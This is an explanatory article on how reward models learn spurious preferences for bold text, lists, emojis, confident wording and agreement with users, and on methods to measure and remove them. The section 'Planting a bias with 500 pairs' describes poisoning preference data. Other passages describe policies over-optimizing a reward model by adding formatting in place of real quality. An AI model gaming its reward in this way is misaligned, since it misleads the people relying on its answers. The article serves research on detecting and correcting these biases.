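# Format, Confidence and Agreement Biases in Reward Models, and How Well They Can Be Corrected

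## How reward models pick up irrelevant features, and how a named feature can be removed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or a suitable tone, which nobody can write down as a rule but readers recognize when they compare two texts. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its answers score higher with the reward model. RLHF is now one training stage among several, and Lambert says it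 mostly shapes style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for a human judge. Researchers have found reward models that give higher scores for lists, bold text, emojis, confident wording or agreement with the user when these add nothing to the answer. Such a feature is spurious, meaning that it changes the score but does not make the answer better when the answer's other properties are held fixed. General language models show similar biases when they are used as LLM judges, which developers prompt to pick the better of two answers.

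Much of the research on these biases is about whether naming and measuring a feature is enough to remove it from the score. Lambert expects this to vary by feature. He considers verbosity and formatting habits easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy, which he attributes to tendencies in human raters that labeling instructions often don't cover.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top. The layer converts the model's internal state at the answer's last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number, the score $r(x, y)$ of answer $y$ to question $x$.

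Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the score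 of every answer to a question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training aims for.

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. Even when raters use a graded scale, developers commonly reduce their ratings to a binary choice before training. Suppose that raters choose the answer with bold text in 60% of comparisons between equally good answers. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores reproduces that share, which requires a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. The reward model therefore learns to add about 0.4 to the score for bold text. It can also learn to reward bold text when no rater cares about it. If careful writers tend to use more bold text, answers that contain it win more comparisons, and the model lowers its loss by rewarding bold text as well as care.

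More labels from raters who share a taste do not remove it, because extra data only makes the estimate of 0.4 more precise. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to using a small group of labelers to represent the whole population of users. More data can reduce other errors, but only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained small reward models on its labels. Performance grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the distance that optimization may move the policy. By that formula, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million improves performance by at most about 22%.

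### What a bonus of 0.4 turns into

A slight edge of 60 to 40 grows because developers use the score to pick the highest-scoring responses, rather than choosing at random with those odds.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model favors bold text and the candidates are otherwise equal, a bold answer wins whenever there is at least one. When each candidate has a 50% chance of being bold, the winner is bold 94% of the time at N = 4. Real candidates also differ in other ways. Suppose the rest of the score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the bonus for bold is large enough that one bold answer outscores one plain answer 61% of the time. With 64 candidates, half of them bold, the winner is then bold about 72% of the time. The percentage rises because the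 winner comes from the upper tail of the scores, where a fixed bonus has the most effect.

Researchers measure how hard a method optimizes by how far it moves the distribution of answers from where it started, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-N, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives this divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 3.2 for 64 candidates. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a theoretical result that, for a fixed error in the reward model, a large N leads to over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

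Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. As Rafailov and colleagues set out, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The 0.4 bonus for bold text therefore multiplies the odds of a bold answer by $e^{0.4/\beta}$, provided that bold and plain answers otherwise have the same spread of scores. If the starting model writes bold text half the time, the optimal policy does so 60% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.4, and 98% at β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used in some of their training runs. These figures are limits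 rather than forecasts, because actual training stops short of the optimum.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, leaves out the separate reward model. They turn the solution around, so that the score becomes $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the question and cancels in any comparison. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

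$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

and developers train the policy on the comparisons directly. Whatever taste the labels contain goes straight into the policy, with no separate score in which somebody could look for it first. The shortcut does not escape over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO-type methods as well, with smaller models leaning harder on simple features such as length. A length correction did not cure it and may have made it worse.

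*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested whether a KL penalty helps, using a "gold" reward model as the true objective. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve rises, peaks and then declines. The penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. This is to be expected, since the penalty limits every kind of change and does not target bold text specifically. Zhang and colleagues explain why policies drift toward format in particular: adding a list is far easier than improving the content, and the bias compounds in online training, where the reward model keeps scoring new answers.

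### Three yardsticks for "biased"

Most tests of a reward model use counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to the same question that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. Studies define passing differently, and the differences affect nearly every number in this literature.

Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text or a list, removed it, and compared the scores of the two versions on 200 pairs per pattern. They write that an unbiased model should show a win rate close to 50%. GPT-4 Turbo as a judge chose the bold version 89.5% of the time. The reward model ArmoRM preferred the version with bold text in 98% of pairs, but the version with a list in only 50.5%, so it makes little sense to call a model biased or unbiased without naming the pattern. The test assumes that the pattern never improves an answer, which is reasonable for a stray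 emoji but less so for a list in a recipe.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ask for a match with human raters. They had a language model rewrite each answer to amplify a feature and then rewrite it again without the feature, so that both versions carry the marks of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Two numbers come out of this:

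$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - \mathbb{1}[h_i]\big|$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other, and $h_i$ is true when the human majority prefers the version with more of it. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher, and it should be close to the share in which the majority prefers that version. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the model and the majority disagree, and it should be zero. Skew can match the human share even when the miscalibration rate is 100%, which happens if people prefer the feature in one half of the pairs and the model favors it only in the other half.

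Where the correct answer is known, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) check in *One Bias After Another* whether the scores are in the right order. For length, their stated target is that a verbose correct answer should beat an incorrect one as often as a concise correct answer does, "not global length neutrality". For hedging ("I'm not entirely sure, but..."), the order from highest score to lowest should be correct, correct but hedged, incorrect but hedged, incorrect.

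A model can pass one of these standards and fail another. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, which is a severe bias by the neutrality test. But people preferred the lists about as often, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate among the five features studied. A model can also pass the ordering test and fail the neutrality test. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for a correct answer and 0.4 for bold text, and nothing else affects the score. It ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but it prefers the bold version in every counterfactual pair, and a policy trained on it will still drift toward bold. Conversely, a model that follows the hedging order favors the hedged version of every wrong answer and of no right answer. On a test set with equal numbers of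 right and wrong answers, it chooses the hedged version 50% of the time, the same rate as choosing at random.

None of the three standards suits every purpose. Agreement with human raters is a weak standard for features that bias people, because a reward model can meet it by reproducing the same bias. The ordering test avoids this problem, but it needs questions with checkable answers, which Fein and colleagues concede many important tasks lack.

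### Flattery is not agreement

The word "sycophancy" causes a similar confusion. Bharadwaj and colleagues define it as agreeing with or validating what the user thinks. In their printed example, though, the user merely asks about the health benefits of exercise, and the altered answer opens by telling the user how right they are to ask and goes on to praise the "insightful question". There is no opinion to agree with. This is flattery: praise or enthusiastic validation of the user, whether or not the content is correct. (Their actual test questions do express opinions, for instance that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so the altered answers may mix the two.)

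Fein and colleagues use "sycophancy" in a different sense. They mean agreement sycophancy, which is preferring an answer that endorses what the user said even when the user is wrong. To test for it, they add a suggested answer to the user's question and check whether the reward model favors the response that endorses it. They keep only questions on which the reward model picks the right answer when the user suggests nothing.

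An editor can cut praise from an answer without changing its claims, which produces a counterfactual pair that differs only in praise. Agreement is harder to isolate because it is a relation between the answer's claims and the user's, so removing it means changing the claims. When the user is right, the agreeing answer is also the correct one.

### Ways of taking a feature out of the score

Developers can defend against over-optimization by combining the scores of several reward models, or by compressing high scores so that extreme values add less reward. Fein and colleagues note that these methods act on the reward as a whole and cannot target a single feature. Explicit bias modeling starts with a named, measured feature and gives it its own term, training examples or internal direction, so that its effect can be removed separately.

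The crudest way to remove a feature is to subtract a penalty from the reward, giving $r(x,y) - \alpha f(y)$, where $f$ measures the feature. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the bold answer in the running example has even odds again. With $\alpha = 0.6$, its chance of winning falls to 45%, an overcorrection that penalizes bold text even where it helps. The right value of $\alpha$ may also shift during training, because the link between feature and score changes as the policy's answers change.

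A regression can estimate the size of the bonus. The analyst adds the feature $f$ as a covariate to the Bradley-Terry model, $P = \sigma(s_1 - s_2 + \gamma(f_1 - f_2))$, fits $\gamma$ together with the scores, and then uses only $s$ as the corrected score. If bold answers are also better organized and the regression has no measure of organization, $\gamma$ will include the effects of both.

A third approach builds the separation into the reward model by giving it two output layers, or heads, one for the feature and one for everything else. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provided the template, using length as the feature. The model is trained so that the sum of its quality and length scores predicts the human choices. Extra loss terms push the length head's correlation with the token count up and the quality head's toward zero, and keep the two heads' weights at right angles. The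 developers discard the length head before reinforcement learning. On a test set in which raters had chosen the longer answer 66% of the time, the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. The resulting policies did better at equal length than policies trained with a tuned length penalty. However, accuracy on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter answer rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below the 50% expected by chance, possibly because ODIN removes the correlation across a batch of answers to different questions rather than between two answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues later tried a two-head design on format.

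Counterfactual training pairs change the training data rather than the architecture. Bharadwaj and colleagues take comparisons in which neither answer shows the feature, have a language model write it into the rejected answer, and train the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer over this altered one. The new pairs offset the original data, where the feature appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. But every new pair trains the model against the feature, and none trains it to be indifferent, so the method can overcorrect. It did so slightly on two of the five features.

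The last approach works inside a finished reward model, without retraining. Fein and colleagues collect the internal states $h$ for answers with and without the feature, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to unit length. This gives a direction $p$. They then remove each answer's component along it:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Here α is the strength of the removal, usually 1. If the scoring layer is linear with weights $w$, the score changes by exactly $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$, so the removal amounts to a penalty on the feature as measured from the model's own internal states. The developer doesn't have to specify how the feature and the score are related. The method does assume that a single direction represents the feature and little else of value. Fein and colleagues found this roughly true of length and hedging but not of agreement with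 the user.

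## Lists, bold text and emojis: measuring, planting and removing a format bias

Formatting is one of the easier features to isolate. A program can count the bold words in an answer or remove the markup without changing the words, so researchers can easily make counterfactual pairs and know exactly how the two versions differ. Zhang and colleagues used such pairs to trace format biases from preference data into reward models, and then into the policies trained against them. They then tried to remove two of the biases, for bold text and for lists.

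### What seven judges prefer

The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Seven open language models answered them, and their answers supplied the 200 counterfactual pairs for each pattern. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge, and six open models compared the two versions in each pair.

The six open models work in different ways. FsfairX is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, and OffsetBias is a version of it that Park and colleagues fine-tuned to reduce several other biases. ArmoRM scores several attributes separately and combines the scores. Pairwise and Skywork-Critic compare two answers directly. Zephyr is a policy trained with DPO, and its implicit reward serves as the score.

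The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the version with the pattern, counting each tie as half. "Affirmative" means an opening such as "Sure, here are...".

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
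| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

With 200 pairs, chance can move a result about 7 points from 50%, so ArmoRM's 55% for emojis could be due to chance. Two of the list figures are doubtful because they don't match the paper's own breakdown into wins, ties and losses, which gives 82% rather than 50% for Zephyr and works out to 71% for GPT-4 Turbo.

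The judges differ more on emojis than on any other pattern. Skywork-Critic preferred the emoji version in 97.25% of pairs, while FsfairX preferred it in only 15%, a strong bias against emojis. The judges agree most on bold text, which all of them except Zephyr favored.

These percentages measure how often a judge prefers a pattern, not how strongly, so ArmoRM's 98% does not show whether bold text could make up for worse content.

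Zhang and colleagues print two cases in which GPT-4 preferred answer B, then switched to answer A once A had extra formatting. One question asked for the length of the shadow of a 60-meter building. Both answers gave the correct figure and B was slightly more rigorous, so this example shows bold text outweighing a little rigor, but not outweighing a mistake. Two selected examples aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

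### Where the preferences come from

The paper traces the models' preferences to their training data. FsfairX was trained on 700,000 comparisons, in which emojis appear in 0.49% of the preferred answers and 0.61% of the rejected ones. The difference is small, but when the two versions in a test differ only in the emoji, a small penalty is enough to decide most pairs. The training data predict the direction of FsfairX's preference for all six patterns.

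Training data predict Zephyr's biases much less well. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Exclamation marks are a little rarer in the dataset's preferred answers, but Zephyr favors them 72% of the time. Bold text and emojis are a little more common in preferred answers, but Zephyr disfavors both. Even if Zephyr's true figure for lists is 82%, the data predict the direction of its bias for only three of the six patterns. The table in Zhang and colleagues' paper therefore does not support their description of Zephyr's biases as consistent with its data. Counting formats in a preference dataset is a useful way to spot possible biases, but it does not replace testing the model.

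According to the paper, human voters share GPT-4's preference for bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, usually in a milder form, but not its preference for emojis and links. The evidence for that difference is weak, because emojis and links are also slightly more common in the answers people preferred than in those they rejected. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, emojis appear in 0.73% of preferred answers and 0.62% of rejected ones, and links in 1.20% and 1.08%. For GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, the shares are 1.99% and 1.40% for emojis, and 1.58% and 1.32% for links.

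So the human votes lean the same way as GPT-4's, only more weakly. Length may explain some of that lean, because the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, and longer answers have more room for an emoji. Zhang and colleagues' preprint gave 0.073% instead of 0.73%, which would have meant a strong human dislike of emojis. The published version corrects the number and keeps the conclusion. These votes seem to show little human preference for or against emojis. They also compare whole answers by different models, so separating the effect of style from that of content takes a statistical adjustment.

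### What a correction for other biases did to format

OffsetBias is a natural experiment because Park and colleagues built it from FsfairX with data that targeted biases such as length, without considering format. In the resulting model, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The aversion to emojis weakened, with the rate of preferring them rising from 15% to 28%, and the mild preference for affirmative openings became an aversion.

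A developer who checked only the targeted biases would have missed all of this. The change in lists is also much larger than chance would produce with 200 pairs. One possible cause is that the new training pairs contained more lists in the preferred responses, but Zhang and colleagues did not trace the cause.

### Planting a bias with 500 pairs

To study cause and effect directly, the researchers planted biases of known size. They started with pairs of UltraFeedback answers whose ratings differed clearly and removed every pair in which either answer contained the pattern, which left about 71,600 comparisons. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained reward models on this mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B-it, an 8-billion-parameter chat model.

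| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

Each cell is a separate reward model with one planted bias. A hundred list pairs raised the preference for lists by 20 points, and further pairs added little. The bold bias grew slowly at first, then jumped between 250 and 500 pairs. The paper doesn't explain why the two biases grew differently. When the researchers planted both biases together, they used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs, because bold tended to dominate when the numbers were equal. The resulting model preferred bold in 83% of pairs and lists in 80%.

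The effect of 500 pairs is less surprising given that the two answers in each planted pair differ only in the pattern. The reward model can lower its loss on these pairs only by raising the score for the pattern, whereas in an ordinary comparison the answers differ in hundreds of ways and the model can learn any of them. The filtered data also contained no losing answers with bold text, so no examples counteracted the planted bias. These conditions are close to a best case for planting a bias, and 500 such pairs might have less effect in a dataset where bold answers regularly lose.

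The researchers first tested lists and bold text in policies with best-of-N. Llama-3-8B-it generated up to 256 answers per prompt, and the reward model with both planted biases picked one. The share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% with one candidate to 51.9% with 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The effect is modest for a model that preferred bold in 83% of counterfactual pairs. Real candidates also differ in content, which evidently decided most of the selections. The shares also rose with the reward model without planted pairs, so the planted biases account for only part of the rise.

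### Why online training amplifies the bias

Training changed the policies far more than selection did. For this comparison Zhang and colleagues switched to a starting model that used little formatting and trained it in three ways with the doubly biased reward model.

Offline DPO samples five answers per prompt from the starting model, scores them with the reward model, and trains once on the best and worst answers to each prompt. Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three sets of 20,000 and repeats the process on each set, using answers from the latest policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also generates answers from the current policy throughout training.

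| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Offline DPO multiplied the odds that an answer contained bold text by about 12, and iterative DPO multiplied them by about 99. Both used the same number of prompts, so more data does not explain the difference. The iterative policy used about as much formatting after its first round of 20,000 prompts as the offline policy did after 60,000.

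The reason is that the reward model can favor bold text only when at least one of the answers it scores contains some. If 0.37% of the starting model's answers contain bold text, about 1.8% of five-answer sets include a bold one. One round of training raises the share of bold answers to about 4%, and about 19% of the new sets then include one. These figures treat the five answers as independent. In practice, bold text clusters on certain prompts, so the growth is slower. Each round of online training thus gives the bias more chances to affect the next, while an offline method keeps using the answers it sampled at the start.

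Iterative DPO has a second source of drift. The researchers reset the reference model after each round, so the KL penalty measured distance from the latest policy rather than the original one. In the idealized solution from the previous section, a bonus of $b$ multiplies the odds of a bold answer by $e^{b/\beta}$. After $k$ such rounds, the factor becomes $e^{kb/\beta}$.

The PPO result is harder to interpret because PPO used fresh answers and also had a much weaker KL penalty than DPO (an initial coefficient of 0.01, compared with DPO's 0.1). Either could account for its extra bold text. For lists, PPO ended only two points above offline DPO.

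The comparison also lacks an online run using a reward model without a deliberately planted bias. Zhang and colleagues do list two policies that other groups trained this way from the same starting model, and their results show that heavy formatting doesn't require an attack on the data. One policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the table above. The other used bold text in only 7.85% but had the most lists, at 57.4%.

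The policies did not get worse by the usual measure either. Iterative DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.2% to 33.1%. However, the judge is GPT-4, which is biased toward bold text and lists, and the adjustment covers only length, so some of the gain may come from formatting. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems with checkable answers, iterative DPO improved the score from 76.9% to 80.5%, while PPO lowered it to 73.6%.

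### Two heads and a correlation

For removal, the researchers adapted ODIN's two-head design from length to format. Call the scores of the two heads $r_Q$ for quality and $r_F$ for format. The ranking loss is the usual one, applied to their sum:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w) + r_F(x,y_w) - r_Q(x,y_l) - r_F(x,y_l)\big)$$

A second term decides which head learns the taste for formatting. Let $c$ be the number of bold words or list items in each answer of a training batch, and $\rho$ the Pearson correlation across the batch:

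$$L_{\text{corr}} = |\rho(r_Q, c)| - \rho(r_F, c)$$

As with length in ODIN, this pushes the quality head's correlation with format toward zero and raises the format head's correlation. The full loss is $L_{\text{rank}}$ plus $\lambda$ times $L_{\text{corr}}$, which is computed once for the preferred answers and once for the rejected ones. A larger $\lambda$ means a stronger correction.

After training, the quality head alone should supply the reward, but the ACL version of the paper states that the evaluation uses only the format head. This is almost certainly a notation error. Training pushes the format head to score answers by how much bold text they contain, so it would score the bold version higher in nearly every pair, but the reported preferences are close to 50%.

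Length works well in a correlation because every answer has one. Bold text is rare: in UltraFeedback, about 3% of answers contain any. If none of the answers in a batch does, $c$ is zero throughout and the correlation is undefined. If exactly one of $n$ answers does, the formula reduces to

$$\rho(r_Q, c) = \frac{z}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which that answer's score exceeds the batch average. The amount of bold text drops out. What remains is a measure of how well one particular answer scored, for whatever reason. Because the loss uses the absolute value, training pulls that score toward the average in either case, down if the answer was excellent and up if it was poor. Such a penalty teaches the quality head to ignore real differences between bold answers.

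To fix this, the researchers sorted the pairs by whether their answers contained the pattern, so that bold answers appear together in the same batches. They skipped the correlation term for any batch without bold answers. The correlation is then calculated from many bold answers, so the quality of any one answer affects it much less.

### What the correction achieved

The reward models in this experiment were trained on UltraFeedback without planted pairs or filtering. The uncorrected model still preferred bold text in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%, biases as strong as the planted ones.

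To check whether the correction reduced accuracy, the researchers used RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They first removed pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, because a biased model could gain or lose points on those pairs through formatting alone.

| Training | λ | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
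|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Bold, original order | 0.1 | 56.0 | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Bold, reordered | 0.1 | 54.5 | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Lists, original order | 0.1 | – | 57.0 | 98.4 | 71.6 | 82.9 | 88.9 |
| Lists, original order | 0.2 | – | 55.0 | 92.7 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 84.8 |
| Lists, reordered | 0.2 | – | 54.0 | 97.5 | 71.3 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
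| Both, reordered | 0.2 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Pairs with bold or lists deleted | – | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

Every version of the correction brought the preference to within about 7 points of 50%, which is as close to neutral as a test with 200 pairs can establish. The versions differed in how much they reduced accuracy. Correcting for bold text in the original order lowered accuracy on chat from 98.3% to 84.2%. With reordering, this loss almost disappeared, and accuracy on reasoning improved by 3.5 points. Lists, which appear in roughly a third of UltraFeedback answers, needed reordering only at the higher λ. This fits the explanation that rarity caused the loss of accuracy.

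Deleting every pair that contained bold text or a list also produced a neutral reward model, but it removed 57% of the comparisons, and accuracy fell by between 3.7 and 7.6 points in all four categories. The paper attributes the drop to the smaller dataset. The deletion might also have lowered accuracy by changing the mix of questions, since questions that call for lists differ from others. A run with 57% of the pairs deleted at random would have shown how much of the drop came from dataset size alone.

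Zhang and colleagues also argue against deletion because it does not fully remove the bias. They point to the reward model in the planting experiment that never saw bold text and still preferred it in 57.5% of pairs. A similarly filtered model in the later experiment preferred it in 49.0%, and sampling error could explain the gap. Their evidence from training is stronger. When they ran offline DPO on Llama-3-8B-it with the filtered reward model, the policy's use of bold text and lists still increased.

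The researchers did not train a policy with the corrected reward model, so its effect under optimization is unknown. They only used it to re-rank eight existing language models. The four models based on Llama each dropped one to three places, and the other four, which included Claude and GPT-4 models, rose. The new ranking may well be better, but the researchers had no human ranking free of format effects to check it against.

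### Later corrections, and the missing test on emojis

A correlation of zero doesn't guarantee that format has no effect. A quality head could reward a few bold phrases and penalize many, and the two effects could cancel out in the correlation. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to Pearson-based methods in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* and replace correlation with mutual information, which also captures non-linear relationships. A small auxiliary network is trained to predict the feature from the reward model's internal states for a pair of answers, in alternation with the reward model, which is trained to make that prediction no better than a guess. The method compares the two answers within a pair, whereas the two-head loss compares answers to different questions across a batch. Li and colleagues tested it on length,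 sycophancy and format, using bold text and lists to represent format.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct format bias in already trained reward models using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents a model's internal state as a large set of features, few of them active at once. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, the markup behind bold text and lists, and a plain copy of each with the same words. The researchers then identified features that were consistently more active on the Markdown versions and set the top ten to zero. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on test pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate format. Most of the format features were in the first few layers, where the network still represents the surface of the text.

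Results for bold text alone are less informative. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found the neurons most correlated with each of five features, including bold text and exclamation marks, and fixed their activity at its median. On the RewardBench pairs that differ in bold text, accuracy did not change for either of the two reward models they edited. But where the better answer had less bold text, the only accuracies they report are 66.67% and 100%, which suggests that the test contained about three pairs.

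None of this work reports a correction for emojis. Zhang and colleagues measured the emoji bias but corrected only the biases for bold text and lists. The Markdown pairs in *SteerRM* cannot reveal an emoji feature, because removing the markup leaves any emojis in both versions. The more recent *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only a reward model's final scoring layer and chooses which attributes to correct for each new dataset. Its stated examples are length and confidence. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether explicit bias modeling can correct an emoji preference.

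There is no obvious reason why the correction for bold text shouldn't also work for emojis. Emojis are as easy to count as bold words, and reordering was designed for rare patterns. About 1% of UltraFeedback's answers contain emojis, including several hundred preferred answers, which is comparable to the number of pairs that planted a strong bold bias. The direction of the correction would need more care than it did for bold text. A fixed penalty on emojis might bring Skywork-Critic closer to neutral, but it would worsen the bias of FsfairX, which already penalizes them in 85% of pairs.

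## Separating style from substance in Chatbot Arena votes and reward-model tests

*Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a statistical adjustment to separate style from content in Chatbot Arena votes. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude models so low. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* points to GPT-4o-mini's use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests.

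### Four style terms in the regression

The ordinary ranking is a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model, rather than each answer, has a score. For vote $i$, the vector $X_i$ contains 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. $Y_i$ is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if it loses. LMSYS adds a second vector, $Z_i$, for the differences in style, and fits both sets of coefficients together:

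$$\hat\beta, \hat\gamma = \arg\min_{\beta,\gamma} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(X_i^\top \beta + Z_i^\top \gamma),\, Y_i\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same loss used to train reward models on comparisons. Here β contains the strength of each model and is not a KL coefficient, while γ contains the effect of each style feature. The regression fits a single γ for all models and questions. The style-controlled ranking uses only β.

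The features are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. Each enters the regression as

$$\text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum measures the difference relative to the combined size of the two values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's length correction instead divides the difference by its standard deviation and applies a tanh function, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same in both cases. The ratio is less suitable for rare features, since an answer with one bold phrase and an answer with twenty both score 1 when compared with an answer that has none.

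| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The coefficient for length is eight times the coefficient for lists, and LMSYS calls the Markdown effects second-order. Most of the apparent preference for lists disappears once the regression controls for length.

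Suppose model A's answer has 600 tokens, 9 list items, 3 headers and 6 bold phrases, while model B's has 200 tokens, 3 list items, 1 header and 2 bold phrases. For each feature, the difference divided by the sum is 0.5. If that is one standard deviation for every feature, each normalized difference is 1, and the style term is 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323. If model A wins 60% of such votes, the total gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Subtracting the style term leaves a strength difference of 0.082, which corresponds to a win rate of 52%.

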